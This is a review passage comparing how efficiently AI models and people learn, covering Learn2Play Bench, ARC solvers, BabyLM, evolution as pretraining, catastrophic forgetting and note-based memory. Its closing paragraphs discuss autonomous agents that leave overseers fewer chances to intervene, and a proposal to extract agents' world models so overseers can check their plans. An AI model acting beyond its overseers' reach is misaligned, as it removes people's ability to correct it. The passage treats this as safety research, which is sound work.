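The models' success was less complete on *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026), a test made up of 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict what a player would expect. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't, so knowledge from pretraining can mislead a model.

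A player attempts each of the five hardest games ten times and every other game five times. In half of the games, details such as the menu or the guests change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues rescale the scores so that 100 is an optimal or very good result, and give each of the five hardest games three times the weight of each other game. The peak score is the player's best score across attempts, and the mean score is the average over all attempts.

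| Player | Peak | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All humans | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peaks than any model, but they picked those humans after seeing the results. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the best one in each counts towards the 84.3, so this figure can combine scores from 20 different people. Choosing the highest of about 25 scores also favours lucky players. The models' peaks are averages over three separate runs, with no such selection. Opus 5.5 had a higher mean than even the selected humans, and its peak was almost twice the average student's. However, the models, unlike the students, could write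 code in these harnesses.

The harness affected scores in this test too. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak score was 57.0 in OpenCode, a general coding tool, and 74.3 in OpenAI's own Codex. Astra and Opus 5.5 might also have scored higher in their own companies' tools.

Li and colleagues also studied what agents should remember between attempts. Kimi K3 did better when it kept complete records of its play than with any of the methods that summarised its experience into lessons or workflows. With Opus 5, however, some of the summarising methods reached higher peak performance. Summaries can also do harm. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination of advanced gems, saw it fail, and wrote itself a rule never to combine advanced gems, which ruled out a combination that would have worked.

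Knowing the rules wasn't always enough. In a game about assigning hotel guests to rooms, one agent had learned which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but it gave each guest the first suitable room and left no safe room for a later arrival. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

### A small world model that learns while it plays

Frontier models play these games after vast amounts of pretraining. In November 2026, Onoda and colleagues studied a much smaller system called WARC, a world model with 35 million weights. It predicts the next frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game from the last three frames and actions. WARC first learns from recordings of people playing other games. In a new game, it uses test-time training: after every move, it takes 20 training steps on a mixture of recent and older moves.

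Copying the previous frame would predict 98.8% of the cells correctly, because most cells don't change. Onoda and colleagues therefore scored WARC only on the cells changed by a particular game mechanic, such as a tile that rotates an object. For each of 69 mechanics in 20 games, they counted how many times the mechanic had to occur before the model's accuracy reached 80% and stayed there.

WARC learned 81% of the mechanics to this standard, half of them within about 80 occurrences. Without updating its weights, it learned only about 14%, so most of the learning happened in the new game. DreamerV3, which was pretrained on the same games and could also update its weights, learned 9%. WARC could often predict mechanics in situations it hadn't seen, but not reliably. For example, after learning how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through the first wall it met.

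Eighty occurrences is probably slow by human standards, given that people complete many levels in a few dozen actions. To find out whether faster learning improves play, Onoda and colleagues combined WARC with a simple explorer that prefers actions with unfamiliar predicted results. They gave each combination 1,000 actions in each public game:

| Agent | Runs that completed level 1 | Score out of 100 |
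|---|---|---|
| Random play | 10.4% | 0.05 |
| Explorer alone | 31.6% | 0.15 |
| Explorer with WARC, no updates | 34.4% | 0.18 |
| Explorer with WARC | 46.0% | 0.46 |
| Explorer with perfect predictions | 61.6% | 1.39 |

Learning during play tripled the explorer's score, but even perfect predictions would have raised it only to 1.39. The explorer searches for novelty and has no information about the goal, so a good model of the game helps it little in winning. Astra had to infer the goals as well as the rules, and these results suggest that much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 is in inferring the goals.

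## How the comparison with human learners should be counted

GPT-6 Astra finished most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the typical person, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. It is the faster learner if the count starts when the game does, but not if the count includes its earlier training.

Counting only experience of the new task favours the learner that already has more relevant knowledge. Counting a learner's whole history makes DQN look more efficient than a 20-year-old person, even though each trained DQN network could play only one game. DQN reached its Atari scores after 925 hours of play per game, while a 20-year-old who is awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience.

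A more sensible total spreads earlier experience over all the tasks it helps with. If a learner has P units of earlier experience, learns N tasks and needs e more units for each, then

average experience per task = P/N + e

Suppose one learner has a million units of earlier experience and needs 10 more per task, while another starts with nothing and needs 10,000 per task. The first learner has used more experience in total for up to 100 tasks, and less for any larger number. Nobody can do this calculation for people or language models, because words, sights and actions have no common unit. Researchers can still report both the earlier experience and the experience needed per task, and test how much the earlier experience helps.

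### A video game with its clues hidden

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, ran such a test on people. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version of the game, with no information about the goal.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
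|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures (enemies look like coins) | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
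| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes | – |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes | – |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped people, but less than knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. With all these clues hidden, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

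This game was too large for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a program that seeks out surprising situations. People needed about 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones. The program needed about 4 million either way. The disguise cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The remaining gap can't all be credited to better learning, because the players still knew that things fall and that arrow keys move a character.

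The program had built-in assumptions too. Hiding the objects or their meaning did not significantly change how many actions it needed, but giving similar things different appearances nearly doubled the number. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, whose design makes it treat similar-looking parts of an image alike.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

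ARC-AGI-3 leaves out recognisable keys and doors, but its games still have distinct objects, and objects that look alike often behave alike. If Dubey's ranking holds for these games, they prevent people from using some of their prior knowledge, but not the most useful part.

### Words heard and words read

For language, earlier experience is easier to count. When the organisers of a competition called BabyLM set its limits, they used an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Qwen3, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that gives:

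36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

27 trillion / 84 million ≈ 320,000

27 trillion / 24 million ≈ 1.1 million

Qwen3 had roughly 300,000 to a million times as many words as the child. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need almost 4 million years to hear as many as the model had. The conversion from tokens to words is rough because Qwen3's data includes computer code and more than 100 languages.

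Children also see, touch and ask questions. Yann LeCun has estimated that a child's eyes send the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this measure the child has had about seven times as much data. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive. Sight probably helps, but blind children learn to speak without it, so it can't be necessary for learning a language from so few words.

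The word ratio also overstates how much text a network needs to learn a language, since Qwen3 learned chemistry and programming from the same data.

### BabyLM

BabyLM tests how well a network can learn language from roughly as many words as a child encounters. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), it has run since 2023 and aims both to make training more efficient and to help scientists study language learning. Its main tracks limit the training text to fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. Only part of that text resembles what a child would hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the developmentally plausible share of the first collections at 39%, with the rest coming from sources such as Wikipedia.

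The winning entries of 2023 built on LTG-BERT, a network that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The organisers reported that these entries scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Ordering the training text from easy to hard was the most popular idea in 2023, but it mostly failed.

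In 2024 these networks did little better than chance on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, and scoring well on grammar is still far from being able to converse like a 12-year-old. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so extra computation made up for some of the reduction in training text. Many entries also trained on the same text repeatedly, which a child can't do with speech.

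*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest round, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The results don't appear to be public yet. A separate competition for Chinese, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), took place this year.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that with as little data as BabyLM uses, a network's behaviour depends mainly on its design, training method and starting weights. Unless there is independent evidence that these resemble a child's, the network's success is weak evidence about how children learn. This is a good objection to treating BabyLM as a theory of how children learn, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that a network can learn much of English grammar from 100 million words.

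### Sixty-one hours from one infant

For a 2024 article in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a head-mounted camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking time over that period. The network learned to give matching codes to a video frame and the words someone said at that moment, and different codes to frames and words that didn't occur together.

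The researchers then asked the model to match a word to one of four pictures. With frames from the child's own video, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, its accuracy was only about 35%. This suggests that much of what it had learned was tied to familiar scenes.

The network had an easier task than the child in several ways. It received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and the test mostly covered names of visible things. The child had also chosen where to look, and adults had often talked about what the child was looking at, so human learning and teaching had already shaped the data. The network also had disadvantages, since it saw still frames and couldn't point, reach or ask. The experiment shows that a network without built-in knowledge of language can match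 some words to objects using part of one child's experience, but not that the child learned those words that way.

### Evolution as pretraining

A common reply to these counts is that babies have had pretraining too, through evolution. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) gives good evidence that animals inherit a lot. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their own species digs. If the lives of all a person's ancestors count as training data, a person has had far more of it than any language model.

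But everything evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which by Zador's figures is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and it takes 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to.

| | Calculation | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | 3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits | 6 × 10⁹ bits (0.75 gigabytes) |
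| List of the brain's connections | 10¹⁴ × 37 bits | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits |

The genome is about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, which Zador rounds to six orders of magnitude. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 450 times as much as the genome. Even if each weight held only two bits of useful information, the total would be 44 gigabytes, still far more than the genome. So a genome can't hold nearly as many facts as a pretrained model, and babies don't inherit English or the knowledge that keys open doors.

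The inheritance can still be important, because a short set of rules can produce a large and useful structure. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which is brief but specifies a very strong player. A genome could likewise specify a good way of learning and a tendency to notice objects. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have some notion of objects by two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, while quick recognition of particular objects comes at 18 to 24 months. The knowledge that helped human players most is therefore also the earliest to appear, although this doesn't prove that it is inborn.

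Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that prepares animals to learn quickly, much as in meta-learning. That seems right, since evolution's role is much more like choosing a network's design, learning rule and starting weights than like training it on web text. Researchers' decades of trial and error are a similar outer loop for AI, and token counts don't include them. A comparison of how many words people and models learn from can reasonably leave out both outer loops, as long as nobody concludes that either learner started with nothing.

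### ARC puzzles without pretraining

If built-in structure matters so much, a small network with the right structure might not need pretraining. Liao and Gu (2025) tested this on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights and trains from scratch on the one puzzle it has to solve. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces all the known grids, then uses that description to fill in the missing one.

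Listing the colour of each cell in a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colours takes about 330 bits, or 3.3 bits per cell. If every column has a single colour, listing the column colours takes only about 33 bits. CompressARC would favour this shorter description, so it would predict that the missing grid has single-colour columns too.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. An ordinary image network with the same data solved 0.75%. Most of the difference comes from the design. Liao and Gu built in the assumption that rotating, mirroring or recolouring a puzzle doesn't change its logic, along with operations such as shifting a shape by one cell. They used the public training puzzles to guide these choices, so the network had prior knowledge even without pretraining.

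Other systems train on many ARC puzzles and nothing else. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) presented in *Less is More*. It has 7 million weights and repeatedly updates a set of intermediate numbers, which it uses to revise a draft answer. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM learned from few puzzles, but it needed a lot of training. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each example. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) puts the training at about 750,000 steps of 768 examples, or about 576 million presentations. The training data included the examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers. The network also learned a separate label for every puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues gave a trained TRM the wrong labels, and its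 score fell from 40% to zero. So TRM has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve the puzzle.

The revising may not be essential either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the pseudonymous developer mvakde reports matching TRM with a small ordinary transformer trained from scratch in 1.5 hours on one graphics card. The result is self-reported, but the code is public. Critics objected that the network trained on all the puzzles together, while a person meets them one at a time. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%. Removing the puzzle labels reduced the score to 24%, as did replacing the three-dimensional code for each cell's position with a one-dimensional one.

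Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck made a more controlled comparison in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). They tested TRM and VARC, an image-based network from Hu's *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026), with and without earlier training on 400 other puzzles. In both cases, each network trained on one evaluation puzzle at a time.

| Solver | Score with only the puzzle at hand | Score after training on other puzzles |
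|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 0.75% | – |
| CompressARC | 20% | – |
| TRM, controlled test | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| VARC, controlled test | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| mvakde's transformer | 20% | 44% (all puzzles together) |

In *H-ARC* (2024), people averaged 64.2% on the same puzzles, but they had three guesses per puzzle and the networks had two. Scores on these public puzzles may overstate the networks' ability. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, TRM's predecessor, had a published score of 40.3% on them but scored only 32% on semi-private puzzles in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

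VARC's 35.5% score is the best evidence here that a network can infer many of these rules without pretraining on text or on other puzzles. But for a typical puzzle, VARC had to be shown altered copies of the three examples about 300,000 times, which took half an hour on a data-centre processor. The copies also contain human knowledge, because whoever makes them has to decide which changes leave a puzzle solvable.

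These systems aren't better learners than a pretrained model just because they cost less. Their training helps only with ARC puzzles, so in the formula for average experience, both P (prior experience) and N (the number of tasks it is spread over) are small. A language model's P is enormous, but it can be spread over everything people use the model for.

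## What researchers conclude about general AI

Researchers who have seen the same results disagree about whether a pretrained language model could learn anything a person can, and about what is missing if it can't. If it could, the cost of pretraining would be easy to justify.

### LeCun: language is the easy part

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. He accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but told *Wired* that this won't lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In June 2026 he said, more mildly, that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way", as Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports. He has a commercial interest in this view,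 since AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models.

Yann LeCun said in Seoul in October that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His explanation is that language models do well on predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict.

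*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that a model should predict a compact set of features that captures how things change, rather than pixels, because the world is too detailed and too random. The model should then plan with those predictions. V-JEPA 2 plans this way when it controls a robot arm. The paper also counts Dreamer 4 as an example, so the proposal isn't limited to LeCun's designs.

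Goldfeder and colleagues also object to generating an answer one token at a time, because errors build up. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that can't be corrected, an answer of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and an answer of 10,000 steps has almost none. This argument now looks weak. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift problem, and it would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to have an even chance of doing so. The calculation also assumes a model never corrects its own mistakes.

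Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, measured by how fast a system learns new skills. In their view, human intelligence isn't general. People adapt well to the tasks evolution prepared them for, but even the best human chess player is weak compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

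GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence against LeCun if the measure is speed of learning. It comes from the approach he rejects, and it learned most ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the typical person who finished them. He could answer that those games are as predictable as code, since their rules are deterministic. Robots are a better test of his view, and large robot policies still need dozens or hundreds of demonstrations to learn a new task. But his alternative hasn't passed that test either, since V-JEPA 2's planner grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts.

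### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, think the main problem is where the data comes from. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that a system trained on human text can't go far beyond what people already know. A system that learns from its own actions produces new data, which becomes more useful as the system improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more. They also want rewards to depend on what happens in the world, because a person grading an untried plan may mark down a good idea they don't understand.

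Reasoning models partly support this view, because developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. But those models first learn from human text, and learning from experience alone is slow. AdA needed more than a century of simulated play before it could adapt to new tasks in minutes.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, want to combine learning from observation with learning from action. They argue that a system that only observes has trouble telling causes from correlations, while one that only acts needs far too many attempts. Their proposed design uses observation to learn compact features and predictions, which then make learning from action easier. A third component controls when the system observes and when it acts, which engineers now decide. Nobody has yet shown that the whole design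 works.

A system may need very little experience if it can read the rules of its environment. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the source code of simulated environments, including StarCraft battles and small grid worlds. Working in OpenAI's Codex, Astra wrote programs to control the players and could revise them after trying them out. They report that these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and that some tasks needed no trial and error. However, these are well-known test environments, so Astra may have seen solutions to them in training. The method also relies on source code, which the physical world does not have.

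### Sutskever: models generalise worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. Poor generalisation could explain why models score highly on tests but make basic mistakes at work, such as bringing back an earlier bug when fixing another.

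Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He therefore suspects that people have a better way of learning.

Results from 2026 have weakened his claim for text and grid games. Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly twice the students' average score on Learn2Play Bench, where some of the rules contradict common sense. But the model may have practised on huge numbers of similar games, like his first student, and the companies haven't published enough to rule this out. His claim holds up better for robots, since Gemini Robotics 1.5 did much worse when it had to adapt its movements to new positions or objects.

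### What the laboratories expect

Leading laboratories expect to close the gap with larger models that learn from the information in their input. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that models may not need lasting changes to their weights for most purposes, because they can take in so much at once. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words. The laboratories also expect AI systems to speed up AI research, which could help find whatever the models still lack.

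The best evidence for this position is how quickly models have overcome earlier limits. In 2024, ordinary language models solved almost none of PlanBench's disguised Blocksworld tasks, and by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a much harder set. The argument from AI research is harder to assess, because faster experiments would help researchers test a new way of learning, but a person or a model would still have to think of it.

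### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reliably achieves many multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its surroundings, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. This is close to the opposite of what the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991. He held that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system could just react to what it senses.

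The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with a probability that the observer doesn't know. The agent can press a green button and then try to have the door open at most r times in ten pulls, or press a red button and try to have it open more than r times. It can't influence the door, so a good agent presses the button for the likelier result. If the true probability is 30%, a perfect agent chooses as follows:

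| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | green |

The agent switches to green at r = 3. A perfect agent would do so only if the probability was between about 26% and 35%, so the observer has learned roughly how the door behaves without seeing it. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to 29.6% to 30.6%. By repeating this for every action in every state, the observer can reconstruct the whole transition rule p(s′|s,a), which is a world model in the narrow sense.

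Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for failure. It assumes that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The recovered probability then differs from the true probability P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 30%, δ = 0.2 and n = 101, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. Even a poor agent needs a better model for longer goals. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 2 points.

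The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent sees the full current state and can reach any state from any other. The agent must always choose the same action in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, δ must be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

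Richens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition rule with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that optimizes only for the next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. General agents can also fail to learn about very rare events.

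Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a general agent must have learned a model of its environment, even if its training was model-free. Similarly, the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan through model-free training. But the theorem shows only that the agent contains the information in such a model. The agent may not use it to plan, and may have needed an enormous amount of experience to acquire it. The theorem also does not apply to BBF, because BBF learns a single goal in each Atari game.

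It only partly supports LeCun. A general agent does need a world model, but a language model that met the conditions would also have one, whatever its developers trained it to predict.

If a general agent must contain an accurate model of its world, training the agent is at least as hard as learning how that world works. Richens and colleagues add that an agent will have to keep learning as it acts if its world can't be learned in advance.

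### Why new training overwrites old skills

Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. That is true of their weights, although models can learn a good deal within a conversation.

Developers can't simply keep training a network, because new training tends to damage old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so the network has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It then trains only on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Gradient training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, so (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

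| | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 1), should be 2 | Output for (1, 0), should be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new fact | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both facts | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network can store both facts, but training on the new example alone doesn't change w₂. Mixing in old examples solves the problem here. For a large model, this means storing or regenerating examples of everything it shouldn't forget, and using more compute to train on them again.

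Another remedy is to change only a few weights. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported a test in which a model learned new facts and then answered general-knowledge questions it had handled before. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network. When the researchers updated only the parts of a large memory layer that the model used most for the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model still learned as many new facts. This is good progress on storing facts, but it doesn't show that a model can build a skill over months of work.

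WARC, the small world model that trains after every move of an ARC-AGI-3 game, shows that changing weights during use can help a great deal. However, it only has to learn one game at a time.

### Notes instead of new weights

Most deployed agents avoid the problem by saving text instead of updating their weights. Li and colleagues measured how well this works on Learn2Play Bench by subtracting an agent's average score in its first few attempts at a game from its average in its last few.

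| What the agent keeps between attempts | Gain, Kimi K3 | Gain, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of its play | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons it wrote after each attempt | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| Workflows taken from successful attempts | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| Whatever it chooses to save in OpenCode | +17.1 | +21.3 |

Astra gained 23.8 points in OpenCode. The five people with the highest peaks in each game gained 17.1 on average, though people who start well have less room to improve. So written records can replace weight updates quite well over five or ten attempts. Agents tended to learn more slowly when the characters or layout changed between attempts, even though the rules stayed the same, and the weaker models lost more.

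Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes are enough for most jobs. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next. No student could play well at the first attempt, however good the instructions. He estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

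Learn2Play Bench weakens his argument as it applies to work that depends on rules, because an agent can write down that stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. It provides less evidence about skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging what a particular client will accept. It also tests agents over at most ten attempts, while an employee may improve for years.

### Zero for long-term memory

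In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They list ten abilities that a general AI needs, including lasting memory, and assess them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
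| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| All ten abilities | 27% | 57% |

The memory tests include recalling the name of someone introduced to the system the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at solving new problems on the spot, but scored no better at retaining what it had learned.

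Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and searchable files as workarounds that hide this weakness. They argue that a long context takes a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, such as a LoRA. Lin's results suggest that a model with an ordinary LoRA would forget too much.

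The total score can be misleading, since a system that cannot retain anything between sessions could still reach 90% under the scoring rules. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system is generally intelligent and objects to giving memory the same weight as processing speed.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a human test's long record with people doesn't establish that it measures the same thing in a machine, or that the conditions for memory and tools are comparable. A person who relied on a diary to recall names from the day before would fail a memory test but could still do their job well. GPT-5's zero therefore shows that it lacked a human kind of memory, but is weaker evidence about what an agent with good notes can do.

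### Forecasts and tests before release

Patel's forecast depends heavily on this gap. In 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. He expected rapid change after that, because copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned, which human employees can't do. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who mistake workarounds for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive. People could also misjudge it by dismissing workarounds such as notes, if these turn out to be good enough for most work.

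A system that learns in use would also be harder to test before release, because it would not yet have acquired most of its skills. Sutskever compared a future superintelligence to a very able 15-year-old who still has to learn each profession, so releasing it would begin a period of trial and error. Dupoux and colleagues point out, however, that a fixed model may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data.

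Silver and Sutton see both dangers and advantages in learning from experience. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in, and it may be harder to understand if it no longer reasons in human ways. But it could notice that people are unhappy with its behaviour and change course, which a fixed system can't do. They add that learning from the physical world takes time, which may slow improvement.

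Richens and colleagues suggest using their theorem for safety. If overseers could extract a capable agent's world model, they could use it to predict the results of the agent's plans before allowing them. The recovered model would be most accurate for agents that are good at long-term goals, which also most need checking. But the method has worked only in a world with 20 states, and overseers would have to repeat it whenever the agent learned something important.
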